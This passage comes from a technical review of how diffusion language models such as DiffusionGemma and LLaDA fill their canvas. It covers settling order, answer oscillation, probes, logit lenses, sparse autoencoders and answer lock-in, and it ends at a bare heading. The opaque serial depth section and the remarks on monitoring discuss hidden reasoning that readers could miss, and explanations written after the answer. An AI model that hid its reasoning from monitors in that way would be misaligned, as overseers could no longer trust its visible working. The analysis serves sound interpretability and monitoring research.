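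Numbers settled first, at step 3.37 on average, followed by nouns at 4.07, verbs at 4.46, function words such as "of" and "the" at 4.92, and punctuation at 4.97. The order was the same in all three runs, but only 1.6 steps out of 32 separated numbers from punctuation. The task was also easier than writing from scratch, since 60 percent of each passage was visible from the start and there were only about nine blanks to fill.

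Training can shift these timings. *DTCA* (2026) proposes a reinforcement learning method that gives individual tokens separate credit for a good answer. On competition maths problems, the tokens the trained model committed included a smaller share of numbers and a larger share of punctuation than the base model's at early, middle and late stages. Lu's order may therefore not carry over to other models.

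Early settling is a poor guide to correctness. In one of Lu's runs, tokens that settled at step 0 matched the original word 62.2 percent of the time, compared with 30.9 percent for steps 5 to 9 and 49.3 percent for step 10 or later. These figures come from the paper's text, but its summary table gives 63.0, 29.8 and 47.3 percent for the same groups. A separate split into early, middle and late tokens gives 62.8, 35.1 and 33.8 percent, with no rise at the end. The earliest tokens match most often in every version, but the late rise may depend on where Lu drew the boundaries between groups.

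Confidence became less reliable as the run went on. Correct tokens ended with an average probability of 0.877, and incorrect ones with only a slightly lower average of 0.819. Lu found that the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.034 at the first step to 0.415 at the end. A network that was 85 percent confident but right about 44 percent of the time would have a gap of that size. A settling rule with a fixed threshold, such as 0.9, therefore requires stronger evidence early in a run than late.

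Lu also used probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from the activations, to test what the activations contain at each step. Over the 32 steps, probe accuracy rose from 57.9 to 60.2 percent for part of speech, from 59.8 to 62.3 percent for a coarse category such as name, number or punctuation, and from 13.4 to 15.5 percent for the exact word. All three curves are nearly flat, so they hardly support Lu's description of coarse labels becoming readable earlier than exact words. The 2.3-point rise for part of speech is smaller than the spread between runs. When Lu trained a separate probe for each step, accuracy on the exact word was highest at step 0.

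The two probes differ mainly in their overall accuracy, and part of that gap comes from the test. The part-of-speech probe chooses among a handful of labels, while the word probe chooses among about 3,400 words. A third of the words in the test never occurred in the word probe's training data, so it could not get them right. Its accuracy on words it had seen was 23.4 percent. The network's own output layer predicts words much more accurately from the same activations, so the word probe's results also understate how much information the activations contain.

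### Correct answers that appear and disappear

The whole answer can also change during a run. In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) extracted the answer from the network's complete prediction at every step, including its predictions for positions still blank on the canvas. They found that a correct answer often appears partway through and is replaced by a wrong one by the end, a pattern they call temporal oscillation.

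In one of their examples, the problem is to find the hourly profit of a lemonade stand, which is 2 dollars. At step 54, the predicted text showed revenue of 4 dollars minus costs of 2 dollars and had the right answer. By step 61, the cost had become 3 dollars, but the answer was still 2. At step 62, the answer changed to 1, matching the faulty subtraction.

Strictly speaking, the correct answers that Wang, Fang and colleagues describe as overwritten were discarded predictions, because LLaDA's standard sampler never changes a committed token. A log of the canvas alone would miss them.

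To measure the effect, they compared the final accuracy with the ever-pass rate, the share of questions the model answered correctly at one or more steps. The table shows results for LLaDA-8B-Instruct with 128-token answers generated in 64 steps. SVAMP contains elementary math word problems, MATH500 contains competition math problems, and Countdown asks the model to reach a target number by combining three given numbers.

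| Dataset | Final accuracy | Ever-pass rate | Gap | Accuracy with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.5% | 80.5% | 12.0 | 70.1% |
| MATH500 | 27.4% | 40.2% | 12.8 | 28.4% |
| SVAMP | 84.0% | 91.3% | 7.3 | 86.0% |
| Countdown | 20.3% | 28.1% | 7.8 | 25.0% |

With answers of 512 tokens the gap shrank to 2.1 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on SVAMP, but it stayed at 11.4 on MATH500.

The last column comes from a method that takes a weighted vote over the answers predicted at each step and picks the one with the most total weight. The weights grow exponentially over the run, so the last quarter holds about 72 percent of the total. An answer that held for most of that quarter can therefore beat one that appeared only at the end. Voting adds almost no computation, since the network makes these predictions anyway. Giving every step equal weight often lowered accuracy, because the early predictions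 are poor.

### How much of the gap is luck

The ever-pass rate can only rise as a run gets longer, because every new answer is another chance to be right. Picking out the correct answer also requires already knowing it. On GSM8K, LLaDA had the right answer at some step for 38 percent of the questions it finally got wrong. For comparison, five independent guesses, each with a 10 percent chance of being right, would include a correct one 41 percent of the time.

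Some correct answers on SVAMP come from guessing. At the first step, when the canvas is still blank, the prediction was already correct for about 39 percent of questions. The problems are short and offer few plausible ways to combine the numbers, so a model can get the answer without working it out.

The voting results give a rough lower bound on how much of the gap isn't luck. Across the four datasets and three answer lengths, voting raised LLaDA's accuracy by 1.5 points on average, while the gap averaged 7.8. In net terms, about a fifth of the lost answers had enough support across the run for voting to recover them. The rest might have been brief accidents, or sound answers that voting missed. On Sudoku, where fewer than 5 percent of intermediate answers were right, voting cut accuracy from 5.5 to 2.8 percent with 512-token answers.

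Two other results point in different directions on this question. Questions with a correct answer partway through had lower entropy early in the run than questions the model never got right, which suggests that the model had some real understanding of them, though they may just have been easier. Wang, Fang and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for keeping the same answer across steps. On MATH500, final accuracy rose from 27.4 to 30.6 percent, but the ever-pass rate fell from 40.2 to 33.4 percent. Most of the temporary correct answers seem to have disappeared without becoming final answers, as one would expect if many were accidental. The comparison is loose because the model went through another round of training in between.

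A better test would count the distinct answers in each run and compare the ever-pass rate with that of a model making the same number of independent guesses.

### The order in which DiffusionGemma fills its canvas

Asaria and colleagues measured fill order on six kinds of task, with 20 prompts for each and five random seeds per prompt, for 600 runs in all. For every position, they recorded the first step at which the sampler accepted a token. A position may settle later than that, because the sampler can drop a token it has accepted. This happened 4,524 times, about 7.5 times per run, and only 220 runs had no such reversal. The order results were much the same when they analyzed only those 220 runs.

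DiffusionGemma accepts between 6 and 26 tokens per step on average, depending on the task, and two tokens from the same step have no order. Asaria and colleagues therefore used a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, (C − D) / √(N(N − T)). C is the number of pairs in which the left token was accepted first, D the number in which the right one was, T the number of ties and N the number of all pairs. Ties still lower the score, so four words accepted in two batches of two, strictly from left to right, score 4/√24, or 0.82.

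Their averages for tau and for ties make it possible to work out roughly how the pairs divide.

| Task | Tau | Same step | Left token first | Right token first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 0.51 | 28% | 58% | 14% |
| Code completion | 0.43 | 49% | 41% | 10% |
| Code from a description | 0.60 | 19% | 68% | 13% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 11% | 68% | 21% |
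| JSON (structured data) | −0.04 | 72% | 13% | 15% |

On the first five tasks, the left token came first in roughly 77 to 84 percent of pairs, excluding ties. Code completion has the lowest tau of the five mainly because half its pairs are ties. For JSON, nearly three quarters of the pairs are ties, and the rest show almost no preference for either direction. One plausible reason is that the brackets, quotation marks and field names of a JSON record follow from the request, so the model can place them before it has the values.

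DiffusionGemma tends to finish the beginning of a canvas before the end, but it follows left-to-right order less closely among nearby tokens. When Asaria and colleagues grouped the positions into stretches of 4 tokens and compared the order of the stretches, tau for maths was 0.59. It rose steadily with length, to 0.70 at 16 tokens and 0.91 at 64. There was no jump at 16 tokens, although a smaller, earlier run with two seeds had led them to think that the model writes in blocks of that length.

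Padding can reverse the result. If an answer is shorter than the canvas, the model fills the remaining positions with end-of-text markers, and the sampler accepts these first. Including the markers gave a tau of about −0.9, as if the model wrote backwards, so the figures in the table exclude them.

The direction of the reasoning also affects the order in which tokens settle. On graduate-level science questions, poems and problems that require working backwards, the centre of mass of DiffusionGemma's settled positions tended to follow the logical order of the task, though it leaned somewhat towards left-to-right throughout. Other models can depart further from reading order. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work in which LLaDA, when free to fill any position on GSM8K, could commit the answer while much of the reasoning before it was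 still blank.

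## Reading a half-finished text

A recorded run contains a dozen or more snapshots of the same unfinished text. Before using them to explain an answer, an analyst needs to know whether a single snapshot means anything on its own. Three tests help to decide this:

- Does the snapshot forecast the final text?
- Is it one coherent text, or a mixture of several?
- Does it contain anything that a reader of the final text would miss?

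A snapshot identical to the final text predicts it perfectly but adds no information. A snapshot that predicts the final text poorly can still be useful, for example if it contains a correct answer that later disappears, which a reader of the final text would want to know about.

Engels and colleagues use "variable transparency" to mean that people can understand individual snapshots. For "algorithmic transparency", they also require that someone could use the snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output.

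Anyone can read LLaDA's partly filled canvas. DiffusionGemma's early canvas is mostly noise, so analysts usually read the top row (the most probable token at each position) instead.

### Why the top row may not be a possible text

Suppose a model is completing "She flew to" with two more words. Its possible completions are "San Diego" with probability 0.4, "New York" with 0.3 and "New Haven" with 0.3. The network outputs separate probabilities for each position. For the first word, these are 0.6 for "New" and 0.4 for "San". For the second, they are 0.4 for "Diego" and 0.3 each for "York" and "Haven". A reader who takes the most probable word at each position therefore gets "New Diego", which has a joint probability of zero.

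The same independence between positions can lead a sampler to write "She sell". In this case, though, the sampler hasn't committed either word. The impossible pair appears only because the analyst reads the best guess at each position.

"New Diego" is still the best forecast when each word is scored separately. Exactly one of its two words will match, whichever city the model ends up with. "San Diego" would match both words 40 percent of the time and neither word 60 percent of the time, an average of 0.8 words. A high rate of agreement with the final text is therefore not evidence that a snapshot is coherent.

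An analyst can check a doubtful pair by fixing one word and running the network again. With "New" fixed, the probability of "Diego" should fall to zero, and those of "York" and "Haven" should rise to 0.5 each. With "Diego" fixed, the probability of "San" should rise to 1. Each check requires another pass, and a trained network will only approximate these values.

### What DiffusionGemma's early states forecast

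DiffusionGemma can predict an answer's length before it has chosen most of the words. Engels and colleagues prompted it to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step, it gave the end-of-text marker a probability of nearly 100 percent at every position beyond 55. The finished answer had 50 tokens.

They converted these probabilities into an expected length by adding up 1 − pᵢ over the canvas, where pᵢ is the probability that position i holds an end-of-text marker. For a canvas of five positions with marker probabilities of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 1, the expected length is 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0, or 3.3 tokens. When they varied the number of sentences requested, the estimate after one step was close to the actual length, and by step 2 it was almost exact. These requests all varied the photosynthesis prompt, which states how many sentences to write, so length may be harder to predict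 for other prompts.

In code, the early states tend to show the structure. When the model wrote a function to find the longest contiguous stretch of a list, it first predicted the function name and the markers around the code, then the main loop. It filled in the tracking variables and comments last, although they come earlier in the function. A snapshot from the middle of such a run can show the algorithm without the lines that set up its variables.

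### How much of the self-conditioning vectors the model needs

DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors are harder to read than its tokens, but the way the model builds them makes them easier to decode than most internal vectors. Engels and colleagues write the full set after step t as

Sᵗ = softmax(ℓ̂ᵗ) · W_E

Here ℓ̂ᵗ contains the network's temperature-adjusted scores for every token at every position. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and W_E contains every token's embedding. Each vector is an average of the embeddings weighted by these probabilities, so a list of all 262,000 tokens with their probabilities would describe it completely. A person can only read a much shorter list, and the experiment tested how short the list could be before the model's performance suffered.

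To shorten the list, they changed the scores before applying the softmax:

S′ᵗ = softmax(f(ℓ̂ᵗ)) · W_E

One version of f keeps the scores of the k most probable tokens, and another keeps the score of every token with a probability of at least p. Both give all the other tokens the same score,

c = ln(R / (V − n))

where V is the size of the vocabulary, n is the number of tokens kept, and R is the sum of e^score over the others. This value leaves the probabilities of the kept tokens unchanged and divides the remaining probability evenly.

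Suppose the network gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.50, "Paris" 0.40 and "Marseille" 0.02, with 0.08 scattered over other tokens. A cut-off of 0.03 keeps the values for "Lyon" and "Paris" and spreads the remaining 0.10 evenly over about 262,000 tokens, giving each roughly 0.0000004. The vector still reflects that 10 percent of the probability lay elsewhere, but it no longer shows that "Marseille" was in third place.

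The charts label the cut-off version "top p", which in text generation usually means keeping the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p. With the cut-off used here, a smaller p keeps more tokens. Engels, McDougall and colleagues acknowledged in a forum discussion that "p threshold" would have been clearer.

Engels and colleagues applied the truncation to every position at every step and tested the model on coding problems, competition maths and graduate-level science questions. The limits already mentioned for logging, eight tokens or a probability of 0.03, were the strictest that did not lower the scores. Keeping fewer tokens generally did lower them. They note that this drop may be overstated, since such an even spread of small probabilities did not occur in the model's training.

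A later replication traced most of the loss under harsher truncation to the sampler. The truncated model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. The replication raised the maximum number of steps from 48 to 96 and the temperature range from 0.8–0.4 to 1.0–0.5, and lowered the entropy limit for accepting tokens from 0.1 to 0.02. With these settings, the model performed well even when the vectors distinguished only the most probable token.

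This strengthens the case that the vectors carry little essential information, but the gentler sampler gives the model up to twice as many passes, so it may recompute what the truncation removed. The model may still use the lower-ranked tokens at its normal settings, and experiments that alter the probabilities directly have found a few tasks where these tokens affect the output.

### Sorting the intermediate tokens

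A short list of tokens is only useful to a reader if the tokens make sense. Engels and colleagues tested this on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They let the model write up to 1,024 tokens per prompt and made it use all 48 steps on every canvas. At each step and position, they collected either the top eight tokens or all tokens with a probability above 0.03. They then put each token into the first category that fitted:

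1. It is the final token at that position.
2. It is a final token at another position up to ten places away.
3. It is similar to the final token at that position, meaning that its embedding is among the 50 nearest.
4. It is similar to a final token up to ten places away.
5. It fits none of these descriptions, and they count it as uninterpretable.

With the cut-off of 0.03, more than 85 percent of the tokens fell into the first four categories, even in the earliest steps. The top-eight lists contained many more unexplained tokens, especially late in the run, when most of each list seemed to be noise. Engels and colleagues still consider these tokens a concern for monitoring when the model keeps its top eight, because they can't rule out that the apparent noise conveys some reasoning.

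The categories are broad enough to include guesses that have nothing to do with the final sentence. Up to 21 final tokens lie within ten places of a position, counting the position itself, and each has 50 neighbours, so as many as 1,071 different tokens could count as explained. Tokens picked at random would rarely qualify, because that is only about 0.4 percent of the vocabulary, but a network's guesses are far from random. Commas, "the" and "of" appear within ten places of almost any position in English prose, so a guess of "the" can count as explained by coincidence. Sorting the same tokens against the final text of an unrelated answer would show how often this happens.

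Embedding similarity is also a loose standard. Words with opposite meanings tend to appear in similar contexts and can have similar embeddings, as can different numbers. If the model first predicts "increase" and ends with "decrease", or changes an answer from 9 to 8, the earlier token may count as similar to the final one. The category shows that the model was predicting what kind of word belonged there, but a reader of the final text would still miss the change of answer.

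The sorting counts tokens as interpretable when they resemble the final text, so it mostly measures how well an intermediate state predicts that text. The tokens most likely to contain information missing from the final text are in the unexplained group. Engels and colleagues suggest that these may be guesses at other meanings of the sentence or readable steps in the model's reasoning, and they call for research on the unexplained tokens that the model predicted with high confidence.

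A small unexplained share can still contain enough tokens for a short calculation. If each position on a 256-token canvas had one token above the cut-off, 10 percent would be about 26 tokens at a single step. The WildChat average also covers many ordinary requests that need little working.

### Words and sentences in several places at once

Sometimes a model's intermediate predictions indicate which word will appear before they indicate where. The word's probability is then spread over many positions, a pattern Engels and colleagues call token smearing. When they asked for a function that classifies sequences of brackets, the word "bracket" had noticeable probability across much of the function's description before it settled into its final positions. Newlines were spread over even more positions.

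Smearing can mislead anyone who reads only the top row. If "bracket" has probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 at three neighbouring positions and every alternative is weaker, the row shows "bracket bracket bracket". But the probabilities add up to 1, so the expected number of occurrences in that stretch is one. Adding a token's probabilities across nearby positions gives a better estimate of how often it will occur than counting its appearances in the row.

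Smearing requires the model to predict a word in advance. Engels and colleagues found none when DiffusionGemma continued a Collatz sequence, where each number is calculated from the one before (even numbers are halved; odd numbers are tripled, then increased by 1). The model could not predict more than one number ahead, so it had no later numbers to spread out.

Whole sequences can overlap in the same way. Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to give its answer before its reasoning. At step 3, the predictions were a roughly equal mixture of two texts, one with a one-digit answer and the other with a two-digit answer, most often 12. The extra digit shifts every later word one place to the right, so the two texts also had different words at the later positions. By step 4, the predicted answer had one digit, at first 9 and later 8,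 and the positions of the later words were settled.

If there were only two versions, the more probable one would rank first at every position where they differ, and the top row would be readable. Adding a third version can make the row unreadable. In this constructed example, the one-digit version has a probability of 0.45, and two two-digit versions share the remaining 0.55.

| Position | One-digit version (0.45) | First two-digit version (0.30) | Second two-digit version (0.25) | Top row |
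|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 (0.55) |
| 2 | squares | 2 | 3 | squares (0.45) |
| 3 | lie | squares | squares | squares (0.55) |
| 4 | between | lie | lie | lie (0.55) |

The top row reads "1 squares squares lie", although each of the three versions is good English.

Recovering the separate versions from the log is hard because the probabilities at each position do not show which words belong together. In the travel example, the same figures would fit a model that gave New Diego a probability of 0.4, San Haven 0.3, New York 0.2 and San York 0.1. A reader who knows American cities can reject that interpretation, but may not be able to rule out wrong combinations in an unfamiliar argument or program. With two candidates at each of 20 positions, there are about a million combinations.

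Engels and colleagues compare sequence smearing to beam search, a method that keeps several candidate texts and extends them side by side. This concerns them somewhat, because a model could use the same ability to weigh quite different ideas without leaving a readable record of each. In the cases they examined, the competing versions differed mainly in spacing. They looked for two sequences with clearly different meanings and found no convincing example, but they think such cases may occur.

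### Reading layer by layer with the logit lens

Besides reading the tokens that each step passes to the next, an analyst can look inside the network while it computes them. The logit lens applies the network's final output layer directly to the activations at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a list of tokens that the network seems to favour at that depth. In a diffusion model, an analyst can do this at every layer and every denoising step.

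In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) applied the lens to four models: MDLM and SEDD, with 124 million parameters each, and the much larger Dream and LLaDA. They measured how often the top token at each layer and step matched the final text. In MDLM, which has 12 layers, the match rate rose at deeper layers and later steps.

| Layer of MDLM | First step | Halfway | Last step |
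|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 11.3% | 20.9% |
| 6 | 3.8% | 37.9% | 54.9% |
| 9 | 3.8% | 53.3% | 77.4% |
| 12 | 3.6% | 60.1% | 86.9% |

SEDD showed a similar gradual rise. In the larger models, agreement jumped around layer 22 of 28 in Dream and layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA. The lens recovers little of the final wording from the earlier layers of these models, although other methods can still detect information there, such as whether a text is positive or negative.

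These rates overstate how well the intermediate states predict the final text. As a masked model fills its canvas, more of the final tokens are already visible, and the network can match them by copying its input. At positions still masked, MDLM's agreement in the last layer rose from 3.6 percent at the start to only 53.1 percent at the end. Agreement at visible positions can also mislead because training may not score predictions there. Dream's training didn't, and its agreement at those positions peaked at 97.6 percent at step 32 of 64 and fell to 66.4 percent by the last step.

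The lens also has to suit the model, so an unreadable result may mean that the analyst used the wrong lens. MDLM adjusts its activations according to how much of the text is masked, and its output layer needs the same information. When Zhou and colleagues left it out, agreement never exceeded about 8 percent, compared with 87 percent when they included it. SEDD, which has the same architecture but a different training objective, reached 72 percent without the adjustment.

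Engels and colleagues had trouble getting the logit lens to work on DiffusionGemma's intermediate layers and suggested trying a version with extra training for each layer. Another method, the Jacobian lens, has since given readable results. It estimates how a small change at a given layer affects the last layer on average, and uses that estimate to translate the layer's activations before applying the output layer. Lenses fitted on Gemma 4 work largely as well on DiffusionGemma. In some problems, an operand could be read from the activations at a position before it in the text, as one might expect in a network that attends in both directions.

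### Breaking activations into features

A position can also contain information that its top token does not reveal, such as the topic or the tone. Sparse autoencoders separate activations into a small number of features, each of which ideally corresponds to a single concept. Given an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

h = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec·h + b_dec

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h shows how strongly one feature is active, and x̂ is the reconstructed vector. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping nearly all of h at zero.

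In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained such autoencoders on six layers each of Dream and LLaDA, with about 16,000 features per layer. The network has to do different things at masked and visible positions, so they trained separate autoencoders for each. To label a feature, they showed a language model the tokens that activated it most and asked for a description. A second language model then used the description to predict which other texts would activate the feature, and its accuracy served as a score. The readable features include patterns related to topics, languages and styles.

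Another check is to replace the network's activations with the reconstructions and see how much worse the network predicts masked words. In the early layers, the predictions sometimes improved, which rarely happens in left-to-right models. This improvement means that the reconstruction changes the computation the analyst wants to observe.

The features show activity that isn't visible on the canvas. Wang, Jiang and colleagues ran Dream on 800 GSM8K questions, filling one position per step for 128 steps, and compared the strongest features at each position from one step to the next. They measured overlap as the number of features shared by both steps divided by the number that appeared at either step. If the strongest features were A, B, C and D at one step and B, C, D and E at the next, the overlap would be 3/5, or 0.6.

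When the sampler filled positions in order of confidence, the features at masked positions changed considerably early on, then settled while those positions were still blank. After the sampler committed a token, its features in the deeper layers kept changing, so a token's internal representation depends on what the model later writes around it. When the sampler filled positions in random order, the features changed less and accuracy was 8 percent, compared with 56 and 59 percent for two confidence-based orders. Wang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that feature changes could help predict performance, but a comparison of three orders on one model is limited evidence.

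Zhou and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out when a text's topic, sentiment and style take shape. For topic, they tracked the growth of features that differed in strength between sports and business news. In MDLM's deepest monitored layer, topic reached half its total growth after 2 percent of the run, and sentiment after 23 percent. In LLaDA's deepest monitored layer, sentiment developed first, with about 72 percent of its growth in the first eighth of the run. Dream showed no growth in any of the three until the last quarter. An early snapshot may therefore show the topic in one model and hardly anything in another. The nearly flat curves from Lu's probes on LLaDA don't contradict this, because most of each passage in that experiment was visible from the start.

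A feature can reliably separate two groups of texts and still be hard for people to interpret. In MDLM, one of the strongest sports features favours "midfield", "winger", "Trafford" and "Championship". Another favours "dyl", "anooga", "rongh", "ickets" and "Sorceress", which few readers would connect with sport.

### Reusing tools made for other models

Because DiffusionGemma was developed from Gemma 4, tools made for the older model may work on the newer one. In one test, probes trained on Gemma 4's activations to recognize 56 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a text was clickbait, worked largely as well on DiffusionGemma. This was despite the two models' activations growing less alike in deeper layers. Probes trained directly on DiffusionGemma, with the network processing text in both directions, were somewhat more accurate.

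The results show that DiffusionGemma has kept much of Gemma's internal representation. But these probes read complete texts, at the last token, and might do worse on a canvas full of random words. Models trained from scratch, such as LLaDA, have no left-to-right predecessor whose tools researchers could reuse.

Sparse autoencoders can also keep working after the model they were trained on is trained further. Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained one set on the base version of Dream and another on the version that follows instructions, then compared them in the instruction-following version. The two sets behaved almost identically in five of the six layers tested. In the deepest layer, the base set distorted the model's predictions much more than the other set did, so a tool that still works in the middle of a network may fail near the output.

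### Opaque serial depth

Estimates of how much hidden reasoning DiffusionGemma could do depend heavily on whether its intermediate states count as readable. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that a model can carry out without passing through anything people can interpret. Calculating it involves representing the network and its sampler as a circuit of simple logical operations, marking the interpretable points, and finding the longest path that avoids them.

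In a left-to-right model, every written token counts as an interpretable point, so the longest path between such points covers one pass through the network. DiffusionGemma can make up to 48 passes before it outputs a canvas. Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds for a context of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Opaque serial depth, at most | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (26B version) | 21,235 | 1.0 |
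| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

DiffusionGemma performs the same computation in both cases. The figure falls from 28.6 to 1.1 because readable states divide a chain of 48 passes into 48 chains of one pass each. If people could understand only every fourth state, the longest opaque chain would be four passes. The figure of 28.6 is also a worst case, and at the usual 12 to 16 steps the depth is about a third of that, or roughly ten times Gemma's.

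The calculation treats each state as either readable or unreadable, but the evidence for readability is a matter of degree. Truncation shows that short lists of tokens are enough for benchmark performance, and the sorting experiment links most of those tokens to the final text. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the argument "is not airtight". Ordinary written reasoning can mislead too, but they see a greater risk with decoded vectors, because a reader who labels them interpretable may mistake deceptive or opaque reasoning for harmless reasoning.

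Their results also depend on how this model works. The self-conditioning vectors are easy to turn into words because the model builds them from word embeddings. A different design, or heavy training that rewards only the final result, could make them harder to read. Engels and colleagues consider DiffusionGemma, despite its readable states, less algorithmically transparent than comparable left-to-right models because any token on the canvas could have influenced any other.

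## Finding working that was erased

An analyst who can read every intermediate state of a run may still be unable to explain how the model reached its answer. Engels and colleagues rate DiffusionGemma as less explainable in this sense than comparable left-to-right models. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* takes a more favorable view, citing their study as evidence that readable self-conditioning vectors preserve the model's "algorithmic transparency", although those experiments mainly tested whether people can read the states.

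### Why the order of events is not an explanation

Different processes can produce the same log of top predictions. If a log shows "5 + 7" settling at step 3 and "12" settling at step 5, the model may have added the two numbers, or it may have worked out 12 directly from the prompt and taken longer to become confident in it. The 12 may also have been a strong second candidate from the start and influenced the choice of 5 and 7.

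In a left-to-right text of 256 tokens, each token can influence only the ones after it, which leaves 32,640 ordered pairs of tokens to consider. On a diffusion model's 256-token canvas, every position can influence every other in each pass, so a run of 12 passes has about 783,000 pairs.

Comparing tasks with known dependencies can help show whether the order in which tokens settle reflects those dependencies. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes two prompts that ask for 20 binary digits under the same rule: write 1 if two given digits differ and 0 if they are equal. In one prompt, the two digits are the last two in the model's own output, and the tokens settled roughly from left to right in 7 steps. In the other, the digits come from a string in the prompt, and the answer settled in 4 steps with no such order. The contrast suggests that settling order does reflect dependencies.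 But this is only one example of each kind, and the first sequence repeats 0 1 1, so the model may have continued the pattern without calculating each digit.

### Length first, and code from the skeleton outwards

DiffusionGemma's early prediction of its own length shows that a state can be readable while the process remains unclear. Because the end-of-text marker's probability generally rises along the canvas, Engels and colleagues can treat its value at each position as the probability that the text has ended by then. The increases from one position to the next give the probability of each possible length. With the marker probabilities used earlier (0, 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 1), the text has two tokens with probability 0.1, three with probability 0.5 and four with probability 0.4. The average length is again 3.3 tokens.

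These probabilities do not show whether the model later fitted its content to the predicted length, or whether length and content both followed from a request for two sentences.

Engels and colleagues saw the main logic appear before the supporting details for many of their code prompts. In a typical function, a line that sets a variable to zero comes before the loop that uses it, but the model may have chosen that line to suit a loop it had already predicted.

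This is compatible with the finding by Asaria and colleagues that the model fills code mostly from left to right, because a strong average tendency still allows a few important lines to be filled out of order. If the model fills positions 21 to 30 of a 100-token function last and everything else in order, the 70 tokens after that gap are filled before the 10 tokens in it, which reverses 700 of the 4,950 pairs of tokens, or 14 percent. The measured share of reversed pairs was about 13 percent for code written from a description.

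### Answers that change once the reasoning is there

In the prompt about square numbers between 400 and 800, the answer comes before the reasoning, so a left-to-right model would have to commit to a number first. DiffusionGemma initially predicted 9 but could revise it. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and changed its answer to 8 with much higher confidence.

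Engels and colleagues describe the 9 as incorrect and the change as self-correction, which may be too strong. There are nine squares from 20² = 400 to 28² = 784, so the right count is 9 if "between" includes 400 and 8 if it does not. The model may have switched from one reading to the other rather than corrected an error. Asking about the range from 401 to 800 would help distinguish these explanations, because the count is then 8 on both readings and an early 9 would be a mistake.

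The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* has two cases without this ambiguity. In the first, DiffusionGemma had to evaluate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², again giving the answer first. Its top prediction went from −1 to −15 to the correct value, −25, during a five-step run. Gemma 4, the left-to-right model, answered −1 and corrected itself at the end of its reasoning. The second case is a riddle about whether a frog can cross a 25-foot pond in 5-foot hops if the lily pad at 20 feet sends it back to the 5-foot mark. DiffusionGemma first predicted "Yes" and then changed to "No".

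Both examples show that the model can replace a wrong early answer with a right one. They are weaker evidence that the reasoning caused the change. The technical report prints only the first 12 tokens of each trace, which leaves out most of the reasoning, and the examples were chosen to show the model's strengths.

In all three cases, the finished text still contains the reasoning, but it omits the first answer and, more importantly, the order in which the parts were written. A diffusion model may have written its explanation before the answer even if the explanation appears second, whereas a left-to-right model that answers first can only have explained afterwards. A log can also show that the answer came first. Engels and colleagues suggest that if an answer settles in a single step and the model then spends many more steps building a convincing explanation, it probably reached the answer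 by a shallower route than the explanation implies.

### Lock-in

Engels and colleagues also saw runs in which DiffusionGemma "locks in" an early answer and the words around it before the reasoning has settled, after which the answer rarely changes. This was common when a new answer would have a different number of tokens and so shift all the following text along the canvas, but it also happened when no shift was needed. The late corrections described above fit this account, since 9 and 8, −15 and −25, and "Yes" and "No" can be swapped without moving any other text.

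DiffusionGemma's sampler reconsiders every position at every step, so a feedback loop is a likelier cause of a locked-in answer than the sampler alone. The sampler tends to accept confident tokens because they have low entropy. The network then receives the accepted token, along with a self-conditioning vector that favours it, and predicts it again. Engels and colleagues suggest that self-correction may depend on the answer staying uncertain until the reasoning has settled. If they are right, DiffusionGemma's training could make lock-in worse, because its second stage lowers the entropy of the model's predictions so that it can finish in fewer steps.

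In *LOCKR*, Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026) measured how often wrong answers settle early. They gave DiffusionGemma and LLaDA-2 maths problems, asked for the answer first and extracted the current answer at each step. They counted an answer as locked if, at the midpoint of the run, it had stayed the same for the most recent half of the steps so far, which is nine steps in a 32-step run.

| Model and dataset | Locked and right | Locked and wrong | Not locked | Wrong share of locked answers |
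|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, MetaMathQA | 63.1% | 14.9% | 22.0% | 19% |
| DiffusionGemma, Orca-Math | 52.5% | 20.6% | 26.9% | 28% |
| DiffusionGemma, NuminaMath | 28.3% | 36.2% | 35.5% | 56% |
| LLaDA-2, MetaMathQA | 37.9% | 59.8% | 2.3% | 61% |
| LLaDA-2, Orca-Math | 38.3% | 60.5% | 1.2% | 61% |

One likely reason for LLaDA-2's higher rates is that it generates text in blocks of 32 tokens, from left to right. When the answer comes first, the model has to choose a number before it has written most of the reasoning.

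The table shows that early stability is a poor sign of correctness, but it doesn't show that the answers resisted correction. Zhao and colleagues label each run at its midpoint, regardless of what happens later. LLaDA-2's final accuracy on MetaMathQA was 42.9 percent, but only 40.2 percent of runs were either locked and right or not yet locked at the midpoint. If the figures cover the same runs, at least 2.7 percent of all runs moved from a wrong locked answer to a right one. Many of the other wrong answers may come from problems the model could not solve in any order. To show that locked answers resisted correction, an analyst would have to find runs where the later reasoning supports a different answer from the locked one.

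Zhao and colleagues also reopened the text around the answer in eight ways and let the model continue. Judging from their best-case scores, at least one of the eight attempts was right for about 46 percent of DiffusionGemma's wrong lock-ins on MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, and for about 25 percent on NuminaMath. The model could therefore reach some of the correct answers, though eight attempts also gave it eight chances at a lucky guess.

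### The digit that became "Gold"

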